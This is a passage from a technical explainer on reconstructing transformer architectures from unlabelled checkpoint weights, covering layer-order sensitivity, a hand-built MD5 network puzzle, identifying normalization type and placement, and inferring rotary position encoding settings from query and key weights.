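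No such product links an attention layer to the MLP in the same block, since both read from the residual stream and add to it. A model with 64 blocks therefore has 128 layers to put in order, alternating between attention and MLP.

### How much order matters in language models

Several groups have swapped, skipped or shuffled the layers of language models. They were not trying to reassemble a network, but their results show how visible a wrong order would be. (In this literature, a "layer" usually means a whole block.)

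Swapping two adjacent layers often changes a model's output little. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, swapped adjacent layers or deleted single ones and found that models kept 72–95% of their original top-prediction accuracy. In the middle of the network, swaps did less harm than deletions. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured the effect of swaps as KL divergence, which is zero when the output probabilities stay the same. Swapping layers 25 and 26 of Llama-3.1-8B gave a divergence of 0.001, and all 31 adjacent pairs stayed below 0.10. Qwen3-8B was more sensitive, and its lowest divergence was 0.056. The Llama pairs include the first layer, so this result is hard to reconcile with that of Lad and colleagues, who found that moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model they tested.

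Individual blocks also tend to have less effect in larger models. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one interior block at a time. This changed the top prediction for about 37% of tokens in Pythia-160M, 27% in OLMo-2 1B and 13% in OLMo-2 7B, although the models differ in their training. The order of neighbouring blocks is therefore probably hardest to recover in the large models that people most want to reconstruct.

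Larger ordering mistakes are easier to detect. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found that swapping runs of eight layers in the middle of an ordinary model reduced its performance to chance. Models that had grown during training, by repeatedly duplicating their middle layers, tolerated such swaps better. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, kept the outer layers of Llama2-7B in place and found that performance declined gradually as they shuffled more of the middle layers. When every layer is out of place, performance may be too close to chance to compare orderings. In *LayerShuffle* (2024), an ordinary image classifier's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 0.13%, about chance for 1,000 categories. A search should therefore identify the outer layers first and get the rest roughly right before it tries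 adjacent swaps.

Weight norms may give a poorer start than they did for Park. Their success is usually explained by the growth of the residual stream with depth, which means later blocks need larger weights to have a comparable effect. But *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) finds that in Pythia-410M, the typical weight size in the last eight of 24 blocks is at most about 1.22 times that in the shallow ones. That difference might be enough to separate late blocks from early ones, but not to order them individually.

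Comparing the weights of different layers directly looks even less promising. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) subtracted each layer's weights from the next layer's in SmolLM2-135M and found that successive differences had a correlation of about −0.50. Wietrzykowski interprets this as a wave running through the layers, but unrelated matrices of equal variance give exactly −0.50, because successive differences share a layer that is added in one and subtracted in the other.

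Layers that nearly commute still compute different functions. Garcia also replaced layers with copies of their neighbours, and this did more damage than swapping them. For layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B, the divergence was 0.334 after copying and 0.056 after swapping. Sun and colleagues likewise found that filling the middle of the network with copies of one layer was the most harmful change they tried. A reconstruction that uses one block twice and omits another should therefore be easier to detect than one that puts two neighbours in the wrong order.

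A model's original layer order does not always give the best benchmark score. According to *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), running layers 18–22 of Qwen3-8B twice improves its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) searched for a separate sequence of skipped and repeated layers for each mathematics question, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the easiest questions from 42.3% to 92.4%. The search had access to the correct answers, so some of the gain comes from trying many sequences until one happened to work. Even so, choosing an order by benchmark accuracy could easily lead to a wrong one. The loss on ordinary text is a better guide, because training reduced it for the original order, and saved outputs from the original model are better still.

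Retraining a reassembled model before testing it can hide mistakes. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) reports that some shuffled versions of BERT, an older text-analysis model, matched the original after brief further training, provided that at least five layers had stayed in place. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that, on average, BERT models with scrambled layers did little better after fine-tuning than randomly initialized ones. The two findings are compatible because the 2021 result concerns the best of 100 shuffles. The best shuffles matter here because they could mislead someone searching for the right order.

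### A network that nobody trained

An earlier Jane Street puzzle gave solvers a complete, working network and asked what it does. According to Jane Street, the designers set the weights by hand, and a student named Alex noticed immediately that they were all integers. Because the weights were not trained, there was no reason to expect negative traces or norms that grow with depth, and Alex had to work out the function from how the network was connected.

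The last two layers were the easiest part. They compare 16 numbers $v$ with 16 stored numbers $t$, using the following expression for each:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-t-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-t+1)$$

For integers, this is one if $v = t$ and zero otherwise. The final bias is −15, so the output is positive only if all 16 numbers match. The stored numbers could be read directly from the biases, but it was still unclear how the more than 2,000 preceding layers turned a text into the 16 numbers.

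Alex first treated the network as a system of equations. Many neurons only passed a value along, and Alex could safely merge them because the weights were exact integers. This and similar simplifications reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but an integer-programming solver still did not finish. A later attempt with a logic solver stalled at 20,000 variables. The sequence of layer widths repeated 32 times with a period of 48 layers, which suggested a hash function, a calculation that scrambles a text into a fixed-length number and is hard to reverse. Alex ran texts through the network, compared the values near the end with several common hashes, and found that MD5 matched.

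The remaining task was to guess a text whose hash matched the stored one. Alex eventually found it by trying pairs of English words. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's account, gives the answer as "bitter lesson".

However, the network's output differed from the true MD5 hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex matched the neurons to the variables of the MD5 algorithm and traced the difference to the first seven layers, which store the input's length incorrectly. Alex reported this to Jane Street, which replied that the bug was unintentional.

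## Identifying the type and placement of normalization

Jane Street's residual network had no normalization, which made it simpler to reassemble than a transformer would be. To reconstruct a transformer, one needs the right normalization formula, applied at the right points in each block. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 400-million-parameter model with each of the two common formulas and found no notable difference in performance, so a model's quality is weak evidence of which formula it uses.

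### LayerNorm or RMSNorm

For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formulas are

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + b, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2+\varepsilon}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $b$ is a learned bias that LayerNorm usually has in addition to the gain $g$. The vector (3, 1, −1, 1) has a mean of 1, a variance of 2 and a mean square of 3. LayerNorm therefore subtracts 1 and divides by √2, while RMSNorm divides by √3 without subtracting anything. The table gives the results for this vector and two altered copies, with a gain of one, no bias and a negligible $\varepsilon$.

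| Input | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, −1, 1) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| doubled: (6, 2, −2, 2) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| plus 10: (13, 11, 9, 11) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.17, 0.99, 0.81, 0.99) |

A stored bias is the clearest sign of LayerNorm. Each normalization then has two vectors of the same length, a gain near one and a bias near zero. A missing bias is weaker evidence for RMSNorm, because some designers leave out LayerNorm's bias. If they also leave out the gain, the file has no tensor for that normalization.

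The last row of the table suggests a test for a network that runs but has unreadable code, such as a compiled one. The analyst adds the same constant to every entry of the embedding matrix. In a Pre-LN model with LayerNorm, the residual stream carries the constant, but each layer's normalization and the final normalization subtract it, so the output probabilities stay the same, whereas with RMSNorm they change. The test also works with tied embeddings, where the edit shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount and the softmax cancels the shift.

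Normalization gains don't always centre on one. vLLM's code for Google's Gemma models initializes $w$ to zero and multiplies by $1+w$ instead of $w$. Its code for Qwen3.5 does the same when normalizing queries and keys. A gain stored this way looks like a bias, but a real LayerNorm bias would be accompanied by a gain vector centred on one. The convention can also change when someone converts the file. According to kitaekatt, GGUF files store Gemma's gains centred on one, while vLLM's code needs them centred on zero, so kitaekatt wrote a correction that subtracts one from all 105 normalization vectors of a Gemma 2 model. Without it, the code would multiply by about two instead of one. Treating Gemma-style gains as ordinary ones would multiply every normalized vector by nearly zero.

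Trained gains may help to put unlabelled layers in order. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined the gains of 16 open models from nine families. In LLaMA-2 7B, the average gain before the MLP rises almost steadily with depth, and about 99% of the examined coordinates follow nearly the same curve. The other 1% deviate strongly and gradually rotate the whole vector. In a two-dimensional projection, the vectors of successive layers trace an arc of about 143 degrees. An analyst could use both the size and direction of the MLP gains to roughly order them. However, the gains before attention show no clear trend, and neither do the MLP gains of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B.

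### Counting gain vectors

If $F$ is an attention or MLP layer and $N$ a normalization, the common placements are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Post-LN:}\quad & y = N(x + F(x)) \\
\text{Pre-LN:}\quad & y = x + F(N(x)) \\
\text{Peri-LN:}\quad & y = x + N(F(N(x))) \\
\text{output only:}\quad & y = x + N(F(x))
\end{aligned}$$

Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. A Pre-LN model with $L$ blocks usually has $2L+1$ gain vectors, counting the final normalization, and a Peri-LN model has $4L+1$. Grok-2 has 257 gain vectors and, based on its attention matrices, 64 blocks. That is four vectors per block plus the final one, which suggests Peri-LN. Without the depth, 257 vectors could also fit 128 blocks with two each. The 105 vectors in kitaekatt's Gemma 2 model fit 26 blocks with four each, plus the final one.

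vLLM's code confirms that Grok-2 uses Peri-LN and that its shared MLP and experts run in parallel. The code adds their outputs, multiplies the sum by $1/\sqrt{2}$ and normalizes the result. Since RMSNorm removes any constant factor, a reconstruction that left out the $1/\sqrt{2}$ would behave almost identically.

Counting normalization gains cannot distinguish Pre-LN from the placement used in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both have two gains per block and one at the end. Hugging Face's *OLMo2* lists normalization after the attention and MLP layers, "rather than before", among the changes from the first OLMo. In vLLM's code, the attention and MLP layers each take the unnormalized residual vector as input, and the program normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream.

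Published descriptions of OLMo 2 use different labels for its normalization placement. Kim and colleagues class it as Peri-LN. Srivastava and Kanan call it Post-Norm, though they note that it normalizes before the residual addition. The comment above vLLM's attention code gives the Pre-LN formula, which contradicts the code below it. The steps of the forward pass are better evidence of the placement than any of these labels.

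Tensor names can cause the same confusion. In vLLM's code for the first OLMo, "post_attention_layernorm" normalizes the input of the MLP, but in OLMo 2 a tensor with the same name normalizes the output of attention. The name "post_feedforward_layernorm" is more helpful, since a plain Pre-LN block has no normalization after the MLP. Analysis software may also use its own names. The *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module* of TransformerLens, a transformer analysis library, labels OLMo 2's output normalizations "ln1" and "ln2", although the same labels refer to input normalizations in a Pre-LN model.

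Some models also normalize queries and keys before comparing them. *qk norm* quotes the code of Alibaba's Qwen3, in which the gain vectors for queries and keys are each as long as one head, and vLLM's *qwen3 next* has the same arrangement. Two short vectors in every attention layer are therefore a strong sign of normalized queries and keys, and their length gives the head size. A comment in the Qwen3 code says that OLMo differs, which implies one long vector covering all heads. But TransformerLens describes OLMo 2's version as per-head, so an analyst should check the shapes in the file.

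The difference can change how many vectors are as long as the model's width. The query and key gains both have that length if they cover all heads, there are as many key heads as query heads, and the heads together have as many coordinates as the residual stream. An output-only model of this kind has $4L+1$ such vectors, the same as Peri-LN.

Several other designs break the usual counts:

- A Post-LN model needs no final normalization and so has $2L$ gains, but normalizing the embeddings brings it to $2L+1$.
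- Kim and colleagues' own Peri-LN models normalize the embeddings too, which makes $4L+2$.
- A block that runs attention and the MLP in parallel can use one input normalization for both.
- Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, used Post-LN in the first quarter of the layers and Pre-LN in the rest, so the placement in one block need not hold for the next.
- LayerRoPE shares four gain vectors across all blocks and calculates each layer's gain from them, so the number of vectors says nothing about depth.

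### How the residual stream grows

Activations can distinguish placements that use the same number of normalization layers. An analyst may be able to get them from a compiled network that exposes its intermediate values, or from activations someone saved from the original. With only a checkpoint, the analyst must run a candidate reconstruction, and any measurement describes that candidate, not necessarily the original network. An absurd result is evidence against the candidate, but comparing the candidates' losses is a better test.

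The most commonly discussed measurement is the variance of the residual stream. Let $v_\ell$ be the variance of its coordinates after $\ell$ layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately. When a layer adds its output $F_\ell$ to the stream,

$$v_{\ell+1} = v_\ell + \operatorname{Var}(F_\ell) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(x_\ell, F_\ell)$$

Post-LN normalizes the sum of the residual input and the sublayer output, so the variance returns to roughly the mean square of the gain after every layer. The variance stays about constant across layers if the gains are similar.

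In a Pre-LN model, each layer reads a vector of fixed size, however large the stream has become. Before training, the weights are random and have a similar scale in every layer. Each layer therefore adds about the same variance $s$, nearly uncorrelated with the stream, and

$$v_\ell \approx v_0 + \ell s$$

*Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi et al., 2024) derives this linear growth in detail and confirms it on an untrained model with 192 layers.

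Training can change the pattern, because later layers may learn larger weights and nothing limits the size of a Pre-LN layer's output. If every layer adds a variance of $c\,v_\ell$, again uncorrelated with the stream, the growth is exponential:

$$v_\ell = (1+c)^\ell v_0$$

With $c = 0.1$, the variance grows about 450-fold over 64 layers.

Peri-LN limits each output. If $\gamma$ is the largest output gain in the model and there is no bias, the root mean square of each layer's output is at most $\gamma$. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so

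$$\operatorname{RMS}(x_\ell) \le \operatorname{RMS}(x_0) + \ell\gamma$$

The variance can therefore grow at most quadratically with depth. It reaches that rate only if the outputs keep pointing in the same direction. If they are uncorrelated and of similar size, the variance grows linearly. The quadratic bound also applies to output-only normalization.

Kim and colleagues measured these patterns in models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens. They ran 1,000 text samples through the models at several stages of training. Under Post-LN, the variance stayed roughly constant across layers. Under Pre-LN, it grew across layers about linearly before training and exponentially later on. Under Peri-LN, it grew much more moderately throughout training. The trends were the same at all three sizes.

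Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) provide matching theory in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*. For Peri-LN, they prove that the average absolute value of the stream grows at most linearly with depth and its variance at most quadratically. For Pre-LN, they find no upper limit on the size of a layer's output in an optimally trained model. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, restores a limit, but that limit grows exponentially with depth.

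An upper bound does not predict a particular model's growth curve, though. In Kan and colleagues' Pre-LN version of GPT-2 XL, growth stayed below the exponential bound. Kedia and colleagues found that a 48-layer Pre-LN model still followed the linear law after 100,000 training steps. The difference from Kim and colleagues' results probably comes from training settings such as weight decay and the learning rate. Constants in the code also affect growth. Kan and colleagues greatly reduced it in GPT-2 XL, with almost no increase in loss, by multiplying every layer's output by 0.1 before adding it to the stream, and a checkpoint would not contain that factor.

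LayerRoPE is a more serious counterexample. It scales and rotates its shared gains by amounts that depend on depth, and Srivastava and Kanan tested it on Pre-LN and Peri-LN models with 1.3 billion parameters. The final variance was 4 times that of ordinary Pre-LN in the Pre-LN model and 94 times that of ordinary Peri-LN in the Peri-LN model. The Peri-LN result is consistent with the Peri-LN bound, which rises with the largest gain, and outputs about ten times as large would be enough to explain it. Srivastava and Kanan's text also suggests that the variance grew more under ordinary Peri-LN than under ordinary Pre-LN, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. A growth curve alone therefore can't show where normalization is placed. Steep growth also doesn't mean that a reconstruction is faulty, since the LayerRoPE models had lower losses than the models they were based on.

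The angle between the stream before and after a layer is less sensitive to overall scale. Under linear Pre-LN growth, each layer adds a vector of similar length to a stream that keeps getting longer, so later layers change its direction less. Li and colleagues found this in LLaMA-2 7B, where layers 20 to 30 barely changed the direction. In BERT-large, a Post-LN model, the early layers changed it least. Two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalization placement showed the same contrast. The angle helps distinguish Pre-LN from Post-LN, but it is less useful for identifying Peri-LN, whose output gains can grow with depth and keep later layers influential.

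### Tests on a single layer

If the analyst can read and change intermediate values, testing single layers is more conclusive than plotting growth. For RMSNorm, dividing a normalized vector by the gain, coordinate by coordinate, must give a vector with a mean square of one for every token, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. For LayerNorm, the analyst subtracts the bias before dividing. The analyst can also double the vector entering an MLP, before any input normalization, and see whether the MLP's contribution changes.

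| Placement | Usual number of gains | Where the mean square is one, after dividing by the gain | Effect of doubling the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | $2L$ or $2L+1$ | the stream after each layer | output changes |
| Pre-LN | $2L+1$ | the layer's input | none |
| Peri-LN | $4L+1$ | the layer's input and output | none |
| Output only | $2L+1$ | the layer's output | direction changes |

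The doubling test is less reliable on attention layers. In OLMo 2, normalizing the queries and keys makes the attention weights independent of the stream's scale. Doubling the stream for all tokens doubles the values, but the output normalization removes that factor, so the layer responds as if its input were normalized. An MLP with a plain ReLU and no biases has the same problem, because doubling its input exactly doubles its output. The gated MLPs in most current models do not behave this way.

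### What distorts the measurements

A few coordinates of the residual stream can be far larger than the rest. Kim and colleagues summarize earlier work on these massive activations, which persist across many layers, stay nearly the same for different inputs and act somewhat like built-in biases. Srivastava and Kanan cite values more than 3,000 times the mean. Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1 except one of size 3,000. Its mean square is then about 2,200 instead of 1. Even if this happens at only one token in a 1,000-token text, it roughly triples the mean square averaged over all tokens.

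That token is often the first one. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so its activations are the same whatever text follows, and many models develop massive activations there. A growth curve that includes it may show a sudden jump in an early layer and then a plateau, even if the other tokens' activations change gradually. It is safer to leave out the first token and plot the median squared coordinate as well as the mean.

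Massive activations can also be evidence about placement. RMSNorm with a gain of one cannot produce a coordinate larger than $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 at a width of 4,096. If a single layer adds 3,000 to one coordinate, either the layer has no output normalization or its gain at that coordinate is at least 47, and the checkpoint shows whether any gain is that large.

When a linear layer directly follows a normalization, a conversion program can multiply the gain into the layer's matrix without changing the output. This distorts the matrix's weight statistics, and the program then stores a gain of exactly one everywhere or leaves the vector out. An output gain is harder to remove because the residual addition comes between it and the next matrix. So if half the gains in a file are exactly one and the other half vary, the varying ones are probably output gains. However, gains can also be exactly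 one because they were frozen during training. Kim and colleagues trained some Peri-LN models with the output gains frozen at one, and these performed only slightly worse.

Sometimes an entire normalization is redundant. *Eliminate pre-attention RMSNorm in Gemma 4 via scale invariance + weight folding*, a proposal on Hugging Face, points out that Gemma 4 normalizes queries, keys and values after their projections. The normalization before the projections divides each token's vector by a single number, which the later normalizations cancel. A developer could therefore merge the earlier normalization's gain into the projection weights and delete that normalization. The resulting checkpoint would have one fewer gain vector in each block but compute the same function.

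### A decision procedure

1. Collect the one-dimensional tensors and sort them by length and average value. Pairs of equal length, one centred near one and the other near zero, suggest LayerNorm. Unpaired vectors near one suggest RMSNorm. If unpaired vectors centre on zero, try multiplying by one plus the stored value.
2. Set aside the query and key gains. Short vectors of head length are easy to recognize, but also check for longer ones that cover all heads.
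3. Work out the number of blocks from the matrices, subtract one gain for the final normalization and divide the rest by the number of blocks. Four per block suggests Peri-LN. Two per block leaves Pre-LN, Post-LN and output-only normalization. For any other result, look for shared, merged or missing gains, parallel layers and a normalization on the embeddings.
4. Use the names if they exist, but do not rely on "post_attention_layernorm". A name that refers to the output of the MLP is more informative.
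5. If intermediate values from the original network are available, apply the single-layer tests to an early, a middle and a late block, since the placement may change with depth. Leave out the first token, and treat growth curves as supporting evidence.
6. Otherwise, build the remaining candidates and compare their losses on ordinary text. If two candidates give the same outputs on every text, as the two versions of Gemma 4 should, either one is a working reconstruction.

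## Identifying position encoding, masking and head boundaries from query and key weights

Normalization usually leaves gain vectors in a checkpoint, but three other parts of the attention equation often leave no tensor: the rotation $\rho$, the head size $d_h$ and the rule $j \le i$, which stops a token from attending to later ones. All three affect how training shapes the query and key weights, so an analyst can often infer them from patterns in those weights.

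### Position schemes that leave a tensor

*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien et al., 2026) summarizes the main ways of giving a transformer information about word order. GPT-2 and BERT learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding. T5 learns a number for each relative distance and adds it to the attention score. Both methods leave a tensor in the checkpoint file. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to distance, using fixed numbers, so it leaves no tensor in the file.

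| Scheme | What the checkpoint contains |
|---|---|
| Learned positions (GPT-2, BERT) | a table with one row per position, as wide as the model |
| Learned relative biases (T5) | a small table of numbers for heads and ranges of distance |
| LeRoPE | one number for each rotary pair |
| RoPE, ALiBi, fixed sine vectors, no encoding | no learned tensor |

Karypis and colleagues' scheme, LeRoPE, is a version of RoPE with learned rotation speeds. Their models store 32 numbers, shared by all layers and heads, that rescale the standard speeds, so an analyst would still need to know the standard ones. Some programs also save ordinary RoPE's fixed speeds next to the weights, but these can be lost when another program loads the file.

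If a recent model has no position tensor, RoPE is the best first guess, but it may not apply to every layer. Llama 4, for example, alternates layers that use RoPE with layers that have no position encoding, according to *周波数エントロピーによる位置埋込みの解明*, a Japanese paper on RoPE's frequencies by 岡, 花房 and colleagues.

### How RoPE makes coordinates distinguishable

Without position encoding, the individual coordinates of a query or key have no fixed meaning. The attention score is a dot product, so multiplying all of a head's queries by any invertible matrix, and its keys by the transposed inverse, leaves every score unchanged.

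RoPE removes most of this freedom. It groups $r$ of a head's coordinates into $r/2$ rotary pairs, numbered from zero, and rotates pair $m$ by $\omega_m$ radians per position:

$$\omega_m = b^{-2m/r}$$

The number $b$ is the base, often 10,000 but sometimes 500,000 or more. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token, while the last pair turns by roughly $1/b$ radians. Before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, pair $m$ contributes the following to the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$:

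$$\lVert q_m\rVert\,\lVert k_m\rVert \cos\bigl(\varphi_m - (i-j)\,\omega_m\bigr)$$

Here $\varphi_m$ is the counterclockwise angle from the query's pair to the key's pair before rotation. The positions matter only through their difference, $i-j$. Because each pair rotates at its own speed, mixing coordinates from different pairs would change the output, but some changes within a pair would not.

Trained models use the pairs very unevenly. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) measured the average length of each pair's query and key vectors in Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations. Most of the length was in the slow pairs, and within individual heads it was concentrated in narrow bands. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026)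 found bands in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Phi families. In a small model trained for 205 epochs, or passes through the data, the band was absent after the first epoch, present by the sixth, and stable from then on.

The bands help distinguish keys from values as well as detect RoPE. If two unlabelled matrices could be the key and value matrices, the one with large norms at particular coordinates is probably the key matrix.

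These studies measured activations, which a checkpoint does not include. But in a Pre-LN model, the first layer's queries and keys before rotation depend only on the embedding, the first normalization and the query and key matrices. An analyst can calculate them for ordinary text without knowing the position encoding or the head size. Rotation does not change the length of a pair, so the bands are already visible before rotation.

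The choice of text probably matters little. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) measured how much each pair contributed to attention scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The contributions were nearly equal in a randomly initialized model and concentrated in the slow pairs after training. They were similar for general instructions and mathematics problems. The paper concludes that the pattern is built into the weights, which suggests that the row norms of the query and key matrices may show it without any text.

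### Coordinate layout and partial rotation

The code must also specify which coordinates form a pair. In the half-split layout, pair $m$ consists of coordinates $m$ and $m + r/2$. In the interleaved layout, it consists of the neighbours $2m$ and $2m+1$. The choice does not affect any tensor shape, but a program that assumes the wrong layout rotates the wrong coordinates together.

Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, rotates only 32 of the 64 coordinates in each head. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, plotted the largest query and key values at each coordinate and found two bands, both in the rotated half of the head. They centre on coordinates 12 and 28, which form pair 12 in the half-split layout. The gap of 16 reveals this layout and, because it is half the number of rotary coordinates, also shows that the rotation is partial. If Phi-1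 rotated all 64 coordinates, the gap would be 32.

An interleaved layout would place the two large coordinates side by side and produce a single band. DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses this layout for its 64 rotary coordinates, which are at the end of each 192-coordinate query. A file's layout may differ from the one its developers used, because a conversion program can reorder the rows. Jonasson reordered DeepSeek's activations into the half-split layout for the analysis.

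Combining several heads is the best way to look for twin bands. The large vector in a pair can point in any direction within its plane, so in a single head nearly all of its length may fall on one of the two coordinates.

It is harder to tell whether the slowest pairs rotate at all. Oka and colleagues switched off the rotation of the slowest pairs in trained models and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on texts of 4,096 tokens. For Llama 3 8B, perplexity stayed at 2.29 with a quarter of the pairs switched off but rose to 84.5 with half switched off. For Llama 2 7B, whose band is closer to the slow end, switching off a quarter raised perplexity from 2.54 to more than 100. For Phi-3, switching off even the slowest tenth raised it from 2.84 to 46. A reconstruction of Llama 3 that wrongly rotated the slowest pairs, or wrongly left them still, would probably pass a loss test on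 texts of this length.

### Estimating the training length from Phi-1's bands

Training tends to put the largest norms in pairs that do not complete a full turn within the longest training text. Jonasson explains this by looking at how a slow pair can help a head ignore distant tokens. If the pair's contribution is lower at every other distance than at distance zero, it reduces the scores of distant tokens relative to nearby ones. A pair that completes a full turn returns to its starting value and loses this property. For a maximum length $L$, the pair therefore needs

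$$\omega_m L < 2\pi, \qquad \varphi_m > \pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\omega_m L$$

The second condition ensures that the contribution falls at first and has not yet returned to its starting value at distance $L$.

Phi-1 has 16 rotary pairs, a base of 10,000 and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, so $\omega_m = 10{,}000^{-m/16}$.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,117 | 1.83 |
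| 10 | 1,987 | 1.03 |
| 11 | 3,533 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 6,283 | 0.33 |

Pair 10 turns by 6.48 radians over the whole context, slightly more than a full turn (6.28). Jonasson prints 6.38, which is also more than a full turn. Pair 11 turns by only 3.64 radians. The measured norms rise sharply between these two pairs, and the largest slow-pair norms are all in pairs 11 to 15.

Jonasson counted 634 cases in Phi-1 where a head's average key vector for a pair had a norm of at least 6. Pairs 11 to 15 make up only 31% of all pairs but account for 97% of these cases. The corresponding limit captured 95% of such cases in Llama 2 7B and 92% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. However, some Phi-1 heads have large norms outside the slow pairs, in pair 0, with an angle $\varphi_0$ of about one radian. Since pair 0 turns by one radian per token, its contribution is greatest for the previous token.

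An analyst who knew the base but not the training length could estimate the length from the jump between pairs 10 and 11. The length should be more than 1,987 tokens, because pair 10 completes a turn, and less than 3,533, because pair 11 does not. The only power of two in that range is 2,048.

### Why the base is harder to infer

Inferring the base requires knowing the training length, because longer training texts and a larger base move the band in opposite directions. Shi, Yin and Li trained three 380-million-parameter models that differed only in base or training length (*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, September 2026). Each head had 64 coordinates, which formed 32 rotary pairs. They located the band by its effect rather than its norm, removing one pair's contribution from the attention scores, or stopping its rotation, and measuring how much the attention weights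 changed.

| Base | Training length | Pairs in the band | Predicted pair | Tokens per full turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 2,048 | 21–22 | 21.3 | 2,650–3,533 |
| $10^6$ | 2,048 | 14–15 | 14.2 | 2,650–4,080 |
| $10^4$ | 4,096 | 24 | 23.7 | 6,283 |

The predictions come from an argument by Oka and colleagues. A very slow pair barely changes over a training text, and a very fast one goes through many complete cycles. Somewhere between them is a speed at which the rotation varies most across positions, and Oka and colleagues propose that training concentrates on the nearest pair. Using both the sine and the cosine of the rotation, the best speed is about $4.49/L$ radians per token. The band should then be at

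$$m^* = \frac{r}{2}\,\log_b\!\left(\frac{L}{4.49}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \left(\frac{L}{4.49}\right)^{r/(2m^*)}$$

Suppose an analyst finds a band midway between pairs 21 and 22 in heads with 32 rotary pairs. The inferred base then depends heavily on the assumed training length:

| Assumed training length | Inferred base |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | about 9,100 |
| 4,096 | about 25,000 |
| 8,192 | about 71,000 |
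| 32,768 | about 560,000 |

The first row is close to 10,000 and the last is close to Llama 3's 500,000, so the band alone cannot distinguish these two common settings.

The estimate of the base is rough even when the length is known. In Shi and colleagues' model, which has a base of $10^6$, pair 14 gives an estimate of about 1.2 million and pair 15 gives about 470,000. Removing the normalization of queries and keys also moved the bands towards slower pairs, from 21–22 to about 23 in one model and from 14–15 to 15–16 in the other.

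Errors are larger in some published models. Oka and colleagues also give a simpler formula that uses only the cosine and replaces 4.49 with 3.66. It predicts pair 38 for Llama 3 8B, but the measured average is 43.4. Solving for the base using 43.4 and the correct length of 8,192 gives about 87,000 instead of 500,000. In Gemma 7B, Shi and colleagues found the strongest positional effects near pairs 110 to 120, while their formula gives 104.

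One of Oka and colleagues' own controlled results fits the simpler formula much worse. For a base of $10^6$ and a length of 2,048, they measured an average of pair 11.6 of 64, but the formula predicts about 29. Shi and colleagues found a good match at the same base and length. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurement, since Oka and colleagues took the pair with the largest norm in each head and averaged over all heads and layers. Heads that rely on fast pairs would lower that average.

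The formula also assumes a single training length, but developers often train a model on short texts first and then extend it to longer ones, usually slowing the rotation as they do. Oka and colleagues found that the band stays near its original position. In Llama 3, it moved only from 43.4 to 40.5 when the context grew from 8,000 to 131,000 tokens. A base inferred from the band may therefore be the original one, which is wrong for running the finished model. Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba trained first on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then on sequences of 32,768, has several bands at positions that vary with depth.

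The band is therefore more useful for ruling out some bases than for choosing one. The remaining candidates can be compared by loss if the test texts are long enough. When Shi and colleagues stopped the rotation of pairs 21 and 22 in a trained model, accuracy on short common-sense questions barely changed, from 42.66% to 42.63%. But average accuracy on six tasks that require finding information in a text fell from 27.7% to 21.6%, and on one of them from 17.6% to 2.2%. A reconstruction with the wrong rotation speed in these pairs could also look correct on short prompts.

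### How training data moves the band

The content of the training texts, as well as their maximum length, affects which pairs a network relies on. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues reported an experiment with the length fixed at 4,096 tokens and the base at 10,000. They generated sequences of blocks, each with a hidden value of +1 or −1, and added random noise to every token. A small two-layer network was trained to output the token 16 positions back. Only the block length varied, from 32 to 2,048 tokens. With longer blocks, the network relied on slower pairs, and the average speed it used was close to $3.02/B$ radians per token, where $B$ is the block length.

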